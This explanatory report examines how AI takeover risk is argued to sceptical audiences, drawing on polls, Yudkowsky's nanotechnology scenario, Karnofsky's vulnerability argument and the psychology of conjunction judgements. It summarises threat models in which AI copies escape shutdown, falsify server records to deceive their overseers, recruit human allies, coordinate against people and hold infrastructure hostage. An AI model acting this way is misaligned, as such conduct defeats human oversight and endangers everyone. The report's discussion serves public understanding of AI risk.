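# Communicating AI risk to sceptical audiences: exotic examples, familiar weaknesses and what persuades

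## Kinds of warning and the question of which persuades

Some AI researchers, company executives and campaigners believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of them think it could end the human species. They want the public and lawmakers to take the danger seriously, but many do not. Advocates disagree about whether to tell a detailed story, point to familiar weaknesses or speak in general terms. Psychologists, pollsters and campaign groups have tested some of these approaches on real audiences, but their results do not all agree.

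### One claim, put three ways

Some warnings that an advanced AI could take control from people use an *exotic example*, a specific account of catastrophe that relies on technology or events unfamiliar to the audience. In one account, the AI designs self-copying machines the size of bacteria, pays an unwitting laboratory to make the first batch, and lets them spread until it can kill anyone who might switch it off. Advocates have long disputed whether describing such machines helps or hurts their case.

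A *vulnerability argument* starts from weaknesses that already exist and assumes no new technology. Criminals break into hospital computers, con artists talk clerks into wiring money, and a new virus can spread around the world in weeks. An AI better than any criminal at hacking and deception could gain a great deal by exploiting these weaknesses alone.

According to a *general capability argument*, people who face a much more capable AI should expect it to find some way to win, even if nobody can name the method. Similarly, a beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which move will beat him.

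To be persuaded by the exotic example, a listener has to accept an unfamiliar technology and a chain of events. The vulnerability argument requires accepting that known weaknesses add up to a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. The general capability argument requires accepting that the world resembles chess closely enough for the comparison to hold. None of the three explains why an AI would want control, so a listener who doubts that it would needs a separate argument.

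Many Americans already accept the starting point of the vulnerability argument, that computers are insecure. The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* that 73% of respondents to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities in every party and age group. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The published results do not show how the two answers are related, and respondents who worry about hacking may well picture a human criminal using AI. Still, the gap suggests that an advocate using this argument can spend little time on insecure computers and should spend most of it explaining how a break-in could lead to a loss of control.

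### Three meanings of "concrete"

People who give warnings are often told to be concrete, which can mean at least three things. A message can be specific, with detail about how the harm would happen. It can be vivid, so that it easily calls up images and feelings. Or it can be close to daily life, so that people feel the risk is near and relevant to them, which this report calls psychological closeness.

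A message can be specific, vivid or close to the reader's own life without being all three. Suppose an AI obtains the key with which a software company signs its updates, and the computers that balance a power grid then install any update signed with that key. That is quite specific, but most readers won't picture anything. Films can be vivid without describing a mechanism. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. The image is strong, but it doesn't explain how anyone would get from today's software to the robots. Theusch also said that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35, and that his main worry was the loss of jobs, including his own.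 That picture is both vivid and close. "AI will change your working life" is close too, but it has no image or mechanism.

These differences matter when comparing studies. One team might add the steps of a takeover to a warning and find that readers now think it less likely, while another might replace a statistic with the story of one family and find that readers worry more. Both findings could be right, because the teams changed different things (specificity in the first case, vividness and perhaps closeness in the second) and measured different things (perceived likelihood and worry). A reviewer who called both changes "concrete" could end up reporting that concrete messages backfire and also that they work. Tests that compare messages by theme, such as extinction against lost jobs, are even harder to interpret because the themes differ in closeness, vividness and the size of the harm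 all at once.

### The 2023 statement

One of the most prominent warnings to date contains very little that is concrete in any of these senses. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. Those who signed agreed that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, along with other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

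Hundreds of people signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the supporters, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

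The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement uses extinction framing, which presents AI risk as a threat to the survival of humanity. It gives no argument and doesn't explain how extinction would happen. A reader could still be moved by the list of signatories and by the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which people already take seriously. This approach seems to have been deliberate. The Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts were worried. An expert who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule could now point to Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed. The statement could help such experts speak up without making doubters think the danger was any more likely.

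### What a message can achieve

There are at least six outcomes that an advocate might hope for:

- attention: people notice the warning and remember it;
- belief: they judge that the danger is real, or likelier than they had thought;
- concern: they worry about it;
- support for a policy: they favour a law or a pause when a pollster asks;
- action: they write to a representative, give money or change their vote;
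- trust: they think better of the person who warned them, and will listen next time.

A warning that succeeds in one respect can still fail in another. A story may get attention because it sounds absurd, but make people less likely to believe the danger is real. People may think a danger is likely and yet feel little if it seems far off or they see nothing they can do about it ("I really don't have anything I can do to control it", Theusch said of AI). Someone who is very worried may still oppose a pause for fear that China would use the time to get ahead. People may say yes to a pollster but not act, because action takes time or money. A prediction can alarm people and get a law passed, then reduce trust when it fails to come true.

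US voters who think AI is likely to end humanity do not seem to rank it much higher as an issue than other voters do. The American magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 6% of all voters. The 7% figure is rough because the poll results are rounded, and the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

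The "don't care" in the title is too strong, though, because voters limited to two choices can care about many things they don't list. When pollsters set no such limit, AI does better. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October 2026. Of these, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reported from AP-NORC polling that about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, while about 8 in 10 wanted the same for lower living costs. AI's standing therefore depends a lot on the question, and some of the difference may also come from the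 months between the polls, but household costs rank far ahead of AI in every version.

Jain, who directs political data at *The Argument*, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives. This fits another result in the same poll, where voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most present. Jain's explanation is still a conjecture, and the figures could have others. For example, "likely" doesn't specify a date, and a voter who expects extinction in 2090 can reasonably vote on a more immediate concern, such as rent.

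### How many people believe in the danger

The share of people who believe in an AI catastrophe also varies with the wording of the question. Besides the polls by *The Argument* and Ipsos, there are two from September 2026. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), published by The Blaze, describes one that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. The other is the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

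| Source | Poll (all 2026) | What respondents rated | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain | *The Argument*, 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Pulse of NH | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| The Blaze | Politico/Public First, 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | the risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
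| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Advocates can quote Quinnipiac's 73% and critics the smaller 27%, but the two figures are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty could honestly answer "somewhat concerned" and also deny that extinction is likely. Because the questions differ in this way, the rows should not be read as a trend.

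People's support for AI policy is only loosely tied to their beliefs about the risk. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of adults must support the standards without sharing that concern. They may have other harms in mind, since 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A milder description of the danger also gets wide agreement. AP-NORC found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that about 8 in 10 adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, and about as many want the same for protecting workers.

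Fewer people support stronger measures. In the Public First poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity and 48% wanted to pause its development, so at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. A campaign for a halt therefore starts with much less public support than a campaign for safety standards, even when both use the same warning.

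### Who the sceptics are

People are unconvinced by warnings for different reasons, and one person can have several. Some have never heard the claim, so they have no view to defend and need someone to tell them what the danger is supposed to be. This group has probably shrunk since 2023. In that year, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The results of a message test from 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally worried, may therefore not hold for liberals today.

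Other people know the claim well and dismiss it as science fiction. Theusch's remark about *The Terminator* shows how quickly such films come to mind, though he did not dismiss the risk. Exotic examples are presumably riskiest with this group, because they can sound like the plot of another film.

Other sceptics distrust the speaker. After the heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement, the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is easy to understand, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% held both attitudes. Distrust of the companies evidently does not stop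 people from fearing what they build, and for some it may be a reason to. Distrust weakens a warning more when the warning depends entirely on who signed it.

Technical experts who reject a particular step are far fewer, but lawmakers consult them. Such an expert may agree that AI will find software flaws faster than people can fix them, but deny that this would give it control of anything important. Or she may accept every part of a takeover story except the molecular machines. A detailed story gives her a mechanism to examine, which a general argument about AI's capabilities does not, but each added detail is another place where she can find a mistake.

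## The dispute over nanotechnology as an example of AI takeover

The best-known exotic example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades and published a book on it with Nate Soares in 2025. He gives the example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

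In his story, an AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is behind the request to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory that builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. The jet stream carries the machines around the world, and they stay hidden in people's blood until they kill everyone at the same moment.

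### Why Yudkowsky uses it

Yudkowsky offers the story as a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do, not as a claim that an AI would do exactly this. He chose nanotechnology because others, chiefly Eric Drexler, had already analysed in detail what such machines could physically achieve, and he thinks that "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point". Drexler wrote a thesis in 1991 on factories that would assemble products molecule by molecule.

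Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to set a lower bound on how dangerous an AI could be. If you see a stranger carry a 50-kilo sack, you know he can lift at least 50 kilos, and he may well be able to lift more. Likewise, an AI that could kill everyone by one method is at least that dangerous, and more so if it finds a better method. Yudkowsky's bound holds only if physics allows the machines and an AI could design and build them before anyone stops it. Drexler's calculations concern only the physics. On whether an AI could manage it in time, Yudkowsky relies on the AI being far better than people at this kind of work, which is the general capability argument again.

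Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out what shape a protein folds into. Yudkowsky says he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, learned to predict such shapes. This is a fair point against anyone who calls a problem unsolvable, but predicting a protein's shape is a different task from designing proteins that assemble themselves into a factory.

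In the example, the nanomachines can also build whatever the AI needs, so it doesn't depend on human power stations and chip plants. Everyone dies at once, which rules out waiting for an attack and then fighting back.

Yudkowsky builds other examples in the same way. His example of using an AI to stop rival developers is burning all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He says that he doesn't advocate this, and that it is a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. Listeners need to understand both examples as "at least this much", but many take them as a forecast or a plan.

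### What critics object to

Listeners who know some chemistry tend to argue about the chemistry. In a long essay, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal tried to find out what "diamondoid bacteria" were. The phrase had no matches in Google Scholar, and the earliest use titotal could find was a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021. Titotal warned that a sceptic who looks up the phrase and finds nothing will assume the speaker is making things up.

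The phrase did, however, have a real research programme behind it. In the early 2000s a small group set out to build diamond-like structures by placing atoms mechanically. They hoped to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to sell working "nanofactories" by 2030. Nearly everyone involved worked on theory. In one of their simulations, a germanium-tipped tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five, though a later paper from the group reported that it succeeded every time. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurred images and switched to silicon.

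Moriarty told titotal that science was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario. Nobody had yet used such tools to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Titotal guessed that it would take at least 60 years at the current pace, if it happens at all. The essay also quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, a failed prediction that hurts his standing with specialists.

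Moriarty's description of what people can build doesn't refute the lower bound, because Yudkowsky's claim is about what a superintelligence could build. But journalists or lawmakers might consult an expert who would dismiss the step, and that matters a lot for persuasion. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of people who worry about AI risk, has already cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the whole concern, calling it "patently ridiculous".

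The discussion under titotal's essay shows how far an exotic example can pull a conversation off its subject. One commenter objected that the real question was whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. He and titotal both put the chance that such an effort would produce machines made of diamondoid at 10% or less, so they largely agreed about Yudkowsky's example but disagreed about how long experiments take. Yudkowsky then said that he now preferred the term "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about missing chemical methods. The new term made things worse, since covalent bonds are the most common kind in organic chemistry and ordinary bacteria are full of them. Trained chemists then disagreed with each other about which forces hold proteins together.

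The exchange continued to closing statements, which appear in *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"*. One side argued that a sceptic in 1600 would have called cars and flying machines impossible. The other answered that anyone who said in 1600 that flying machines were at least a century away would have been right. By then, a reader who wanted to know whether people could keep control of AI would have had to read a lot of chemistry and some history of technology.

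Another complaint is that the story may lead listeners to picture an AI that hates people, and then to ask why it would. An AI that secretly orders proteins and sets a timer behaves much like a brilliant human terrorist. One advocate proposed comparing AI to a wildfire instead. A fire burns whatever is hot enough to catch, without malice. An AI that pursued a goal with enough skill would similarly use every opening it found, and could exploit every computer flaw and every official who takes bribes at once. The advocate conceded that the nanotechnology story assumes less, and tested neither version on anyone. The fire comparison removes the hatred, but it also removes the planning, so listeners may expect visible warning signs before an AI caused harm.

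The oldest objection is that the example isn't needed. In 2013 a writer with a background in materials science, posting as leplen on the discussion site LessWrong, argued this in *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI", then the usual name for AI that is safe for people). Leplen found it easy to believe that a smarter-than-human AI could take over the world by manipulating people, rigging elections and making friends. Molecular machines seemed to leplen less likely than the AI itself, so adding them could only weaken the story. Leplen was also nervous about showing colleagues writing that included them. Leplen thought that someone who came across the nanotechnology first would have dismissed the movement as soft science fiction, and physicists were exactly the people it wanted to recruit.

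A line calling nanotechnology "needlessly science-fictional" has since circulated under leplen's name, but a commenter who agreed with the post wrote it. Another commenter read Yudkowsky more generously, taking nanotechnology as one of a dozen powerful technologies an AI might use. That reading makes the argument stronger, but it also means leplen was right that no particular one is necessary.

### The case without new technology

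If nanotechnology is unnecessary, someone has to show that the argument works without it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, attempted this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). His is the fullest version of the vulnerability argument. In outline:

1. Companies will build an AI that can do nearly any job a person can do remotely from a computer. It need not be smarter than people.
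2. Such an AI costs far more to train than to run, so whoever trains the first one can afford to run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies can earn money and rent more computers, which lets their numbers grow further.
4. Computers have security holes, server companies rent to customers they never meet, and people give in to deception, bribes and threats.
5. By using these weaknesses, the copies can secure places to run where nobody is able to switch them off.
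6. The copies cooperate with one another against people.

He concludes that they could defeat humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would want to, and supposes for the sake of argument that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that try to overthrow them.

Human-level AI is the only new technology this argument strictly needs. Karnofsky treated 2036 as a fairly early date for it. A listener who thinks such AI is impossible will reject the argument, but would have rejected the nanotechnology story too.

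Karnofsky calculated the number of copies by assuming that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The total depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the central estimate in the forecast he drew on, and using the central estimate without changing the training figure reduces the total to about 30 million. But he notes that using the central estimates throughout would raise the total, because training would then take more computing power. Either way, the number is very large for a group of skilled workers under one owner.

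It is less certain how quickly the copies could multiply from there. Karnofsky suggests they could trade on markets, develop technologies and end up with an economy at least as big as the human one. But hundreds of millions of equally skilled workers would compete for the same work and drive down what each could earn, and chip factories take years to build. The argument would hold even if growth were much slower than he implies, because the starting number is already large.

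Karnofsky's own evidence that computers are insecure is thin. He gives his "general impression" that security holes are widespread, and supports it with a list of serious breaches, some quotations and a cartoon. This weakness matters little, because polling on AI and hacking shows that few people disagree. It is harder to show that AIs could keep running safely after breaking in. Karnofsky describes two ways for them to find a safe base. They could recruit human allies to rent property and servers under their own names, so that the authorities would see only an ordinary business. Or they could falsify the records on a company's servers, so that the staff believed the copies were hard at work while they pursued their own plans. Criminals do both on a small scale. It is reasonable to ask whether anyone could hide millions of AIs and the electricity they use, and Karnofsky calls this part of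 his essay speculative. He adds that the base wouldn't have to stay secret once it was dangerous enough to make governments hesitate to attack it.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the AIs would cooperate with each other, which is also its least supported assumption. Karnofsky uses it to answer several objections. He argues that AIs held by many companies and governments would not keep each other in check if they all sided against people, and that defenders could not rely on their own AIs to find the intruders if those AIs were part of the plot. A guest on Bankless, a finance podcast that had recently interviewed Yudkowsky, complained that warnings of this kind assume AIs would have none of the problems that human groups have in organising themselves and keeping the peace. In the discussion of nanotechnology, titotal similarly expected at least some AIs to betray the plan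 in exchange for better treatment from people.

Karnofsky answers in the essay that AIs could coordinate by, for example, emailing one another. This explains how they could communicate, but not why they would agree on anything. His argument is stronger if the AIs are all copies of a single system, because they might then share goals, and weaker if rival companies have trained different systems.

Karnofsky's conclusion is also milder than Yudkowsky's. His AIs may win by confining people, so they can go on using human workers, allies and factories. An advocate who uses his argument to claim that everyone will die has left out a step. His scenario also has some exotic elements, since his AIs may research biological weapons or build armies of robots, but a general would at least recognise these as military threats.

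Karnofsky made the argument again in a long interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), whose title adds "even if they're no smarter than humans". *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reader's response, thanks him for making the case to sceptics, but also reports accepting the point intellectually while feeling serious objections at a less conceptual level. This is one reaction from someone already interested in the subject, so it doesn't show how well the argument works on actual sceptics.

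### Why a pandemic is not a simple substitute

An obvious way to fix Yudkowsky's story is to replace the molecular machines with an engineered disease, because everyone has lived through a pandemic and can fear one without understanding any chemistry. One commenter suggested several engineered pandemics a month, each moderately worse than natural ones, with ordinary robots maintaining the AI's computers afterwards.

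The main reply to this idea appears to be Yudkowsky's own, since its writer calls the case "my own larger argument" and returns to an example Yudkowsky often uses. The writer argues that an AI needs people to supply its computers with power and parts, so if it kills them before it has its own means of production, it soon stops running. In the nanotechnology example, molecular machines kill people and also replace their labour, whereas a disease would only kill. The writer preferred algae as a substitute, since they are already microscopic, solar-powered and self-copying, and an AI might redesign them to build what it needs. He also worried that talk of pandemics would lead people to imagine a film plot in which heroes beat the disease and track down the AI's hiding place.

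A different commenter had changed the story to address the production problem. In this version, the AI releases a disease and controls a drug that suppresses it without curing it. The AI gives the drug to a small group of people chosen for their docility, who maintain its hardware and start building a new industrial base while everyone else dies. The commenter used this version with people who doubted nanotechnology but insisted on a concrete example, and found that it struck them as "less sci-fi" and was perhaps more convincing.

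The commenter's trial of the story is the closest thing to a test in the dispute, and it's very weak evidence. They told it to fewer than ten people, in conversation, with no comparison group, and judged the results themselves. The listeners had already rejected the nanotechnology example, so almost any alternative might have seemed better. The revised story is also more elaborate than the original, and an AI rationing medicine to a chosen few isn't obviously less like a film plot.

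The person who wrote the main reply first denied that a moderately intelligent AI could rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots. In a later comment, apparently by the same person, he conceded that he expected a superintelligence could do it with those robots. If so, even the extinction version of the argument doesn't need nanotechnology, provided the AI is intelligent enough. But a listener who doubted the molecular machines is then being asked to trust in the AI's intelligence instead.

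### Naming a route, and the risk that listeners block it

Suppose a doubter asks how an AI stuck inside a computer could harm anyone. One piece of advice from within the movement is to notice that this is a question about what an AI *could* do, and to answer it with the plainest route available. Someone who wonders whether an AI could make ice doesn't need to hear about the powers of superior intelligence. It could order an ice machine online and hire someone to plug it in. On takeover, the suggested answer is that an AI could break into devices connected to the internet and hold them hostage. Smart meters can cut the power to buildings, and hackers can disable cars. The speaker can then list cases in which human hackers have already done such things. (Killing everyone while keeping the power stations running is harder, the same adviser admits.)

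The weakness of this advice is that a listener can accept the route, think of a way to block it, and feel safe. A lawmaker who hears that an AI could shut off the power through smart meters may fund better smart meters. That would be worth doing, but the AI could still blackmail the engineers. The person who gave the advice knew about this problem and accepted it, reasoning that a listener who believes in a real but fixable threat is better informed than one who believes software can't affect the physical world.

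Exotic stories also have the weakness that listeners can respond by proposing a way to block the particular route described. In Yudkowsky's example, an obvious response is to make companies screen the DNA sequences that customers send them. A speaker can reduce the problem by giving two or three unrelated routes and saying that they are illustrations. Karnofsky does something like this when he writes that his AIs could mix and match their methods. Even so, some listeners will try to answer each route in turn.

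The general capability argument avoids the problem because it doesn't include a specific route. At a TED conference in 2023, the host Chris Anderson asked Yudkowsky to describe one or two ways in which an AI might destroy humanity. Yudkowsky began by saying that nobody can predict exactly where a better chess program will move. He then asked the audience to imagine sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. The people who built it would still be surprised when cold air came out, because it relies on a law of nature that they didn't know. Listeners can't object to a specific route if none is given, and anyone who has lost to a chess program knows that it can be reasonable to predict defeat without predicting the moves.

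Sceptics reply that the comparison leaves out what makes the real world difficult. *Contra EY* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's essay, complains that he shows little interest in how an AI would destroy humanity, and asks whether it could do so without trial and error. A chess program can practise against itself millions of times because the rules are fixed and each game takes very little computing. As titotal pointed out, an AI trying to build a new kind of machine has to order parts, wait for deliveries and find out why the last experiment failed. Other sceptics suspect a trick of definition. If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as it commonly does, then a superintelligence wins by definition, and nobody has shown that skill at thinking brings that kind of power.

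Chess players also start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who gives up his queen at the start can lose to a decent club player, and in a contest with an AI, people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the switches. So the comparison is convincing only to someone who already thinks that the AI's advantage in skill outweighs its disadvantage in resources. Karnofsky's argument is a better reply to a doubter who says "that's just chess" than another remark about grandmasters, because it explains how an AI could gain resources without being any cleverer than people.

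### Tact or concealment

A speaker might privately expect an AI to use something like nanotechnology but open with hacked computers because the audience will take that example more seriously. Is she being tactful or hiding what she thinks?

Some advocates regard leaving out nanotechnology as hiding part of the case. They argue that AGI is above all a technology for inventing other technologies, so a public that can't discuss anything strange can't discuss AGI at all. They find it manipulative to begin with normal-sounding claims and introduce the rest once people have committed. They also doubt that it would work, because arguments circulate freely and no one controls the order in which newcomers meet them. Anyone who looks up Yudkowsky after a talk about computer security can find the diamondoid bacteria within minutes. Sharp listeners may also notice that they are getting a weaker argument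 chosen because it sounds more acceptable, and trust the speaker less from then on.

Others think it is ordinary good manners to begin with a less exotic example, just as a teacher doesn't start with the hardest chapter. If hacked computers are enough to establish the danger, the speaker can use that example and add that something much smarter than people would probably do stranger things. One advocate who took this side was not convinced that nanotechnology would work, and so was not hiding a belief in it. A commenter who defended candour partly agreed. This commenter advised speakers to be open about their weird beliefs and at least mention nanotechnology, but said they needn't focus on it where the argument doesn't depend on it.

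The two sides are closer than they sound, and most cases can be settled by separating what an AI *could* do from what the speaker thinks it *would* do. A speaker who says "here is one way an AI could do it" is being honest if she believes it would work. If someone then asks what she expects and she repeats the hacked computers example, she is concealing her view. She is also misleading people if she offers a route she thinks would fail, which is why Yudkowsky could not honestly substitute a plain pandemic. Karnofsky's essay is a good model. He lists the superhuman powers other writers fear, including advanced weapons, and tells readers already convinced by them that they can skip ahead. He then says he doesn't think the danger depends on those powers, and makes his case without them.

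## How added detail affects judgements of likelihood

Leplen complained that adding molecular machines to a takeover story could only weaken it. This is right as a point about probability, but people often don't judge stories that way. In experiments, some added details made an event seem more likely and others made it seem less likely, often in ways that violated the rules of probability.

### The arithmetic of a story

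Under the conjunction rule, two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), whether or not A and B are related. An AI can't deceive a laboratory and release a disease without deceiving a laboratory, so the longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one.

Suppose a takeover story has five steps. An AI copies itself to outside servers, earns money, hires people who don't know what they are working for, gets control of a power grid and uses it to stop anyone switching it off. If each step is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A listener who finds every step believable should still think the whole story probably won't happen.

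The 33% applies to this one story, and an AI might take control in some other way. Such calculations are also easy to get badly wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump's campaign would have to survive and gave him a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. (Six stages at 50% each come to about 2%.) Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, uses this forecast to illustrate the general mistake of listing many stages that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities into a very small number.

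A sceptic can make the mistake by rating each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened, which makes the overall probability too low. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should go up. Likewise, an AI that has already earned money and hired staff is probably capable enough to manage the next step.

### Why a longer story can sound likelier

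Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people judging by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so the added detail makes the description fit her better while making it less likely to be true.

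Another of their experiments is closer to warnings about AI because it concerned forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. Students made the same kind of error about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They estimated a 2.2% probability of such a flood anywhere in North America from any cause, but 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

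In a problem about a businessman under police investigation, 23% of students ranked his having killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict. In a second group, whose version added that he killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Not every added cause has this effect. From problems of this type, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive or cause tends to raise an event's judged probability when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted.

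The nanotechnology example fails the second condition for a listener who thinks molecular machines are impossible, so the Istanbul result gives no reason to expect it to persuade her. A break-in at a power company seems likely enough to most people, but they have already thought of it. By the same reasoning, the detail most likely to raise their estimate is a believable step they haven't considered, such as how an AI could use the break-in to stop people switching it off. This is an extrapolation from Tversky and Kahneman's examples of murders and floods, since they didn't test anything of this kind.

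### How much depends on the wording

Psychologists have argued ever since about what these results mean. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", because the other option mentioned feminism. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller more likely. When another group chose which description to bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several courses still made the error.

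This misreading can't explain the Istanbul result. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read the plain suspension as "suspension but no invasion".

The word "probable" also causes confusion, since in ordinary speech it can mean something closer to "plausible". In one version of a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made this error, and the figure fell to 11% among those who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer based much of his criticism on results like these. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reports his argument that many such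 biases "disappear" when the question is about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

Either way, the error isn't a fixed feature of how people think. It is less clear that changing the wording would help with questions about AI. The change worked on questions about groups of real people, whereas nobody can count AI takeovers in a sample of 100 worlds.

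A more basic objection is that the forecasters may have learned something from the question. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, connect the effect with learning. An analyst who hadn't thought of Poland would find a believable cause in the question, and could sensibly conclude that a suspension was likelier than she had supposed. In that case, the other group guessed too low because they had failed to imagine the cause. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth.

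### Naming the ways an event could happen

So far the added details have been joined by "and". A speaker can also join them by "or", as when she says that an AI could gain control by hacking, bribery or blackmail. If such a list only spells out what "gain control" already included, the probability stays the same. People's judgements often change anyway, and Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, tried to explain why. In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. The formula is

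judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

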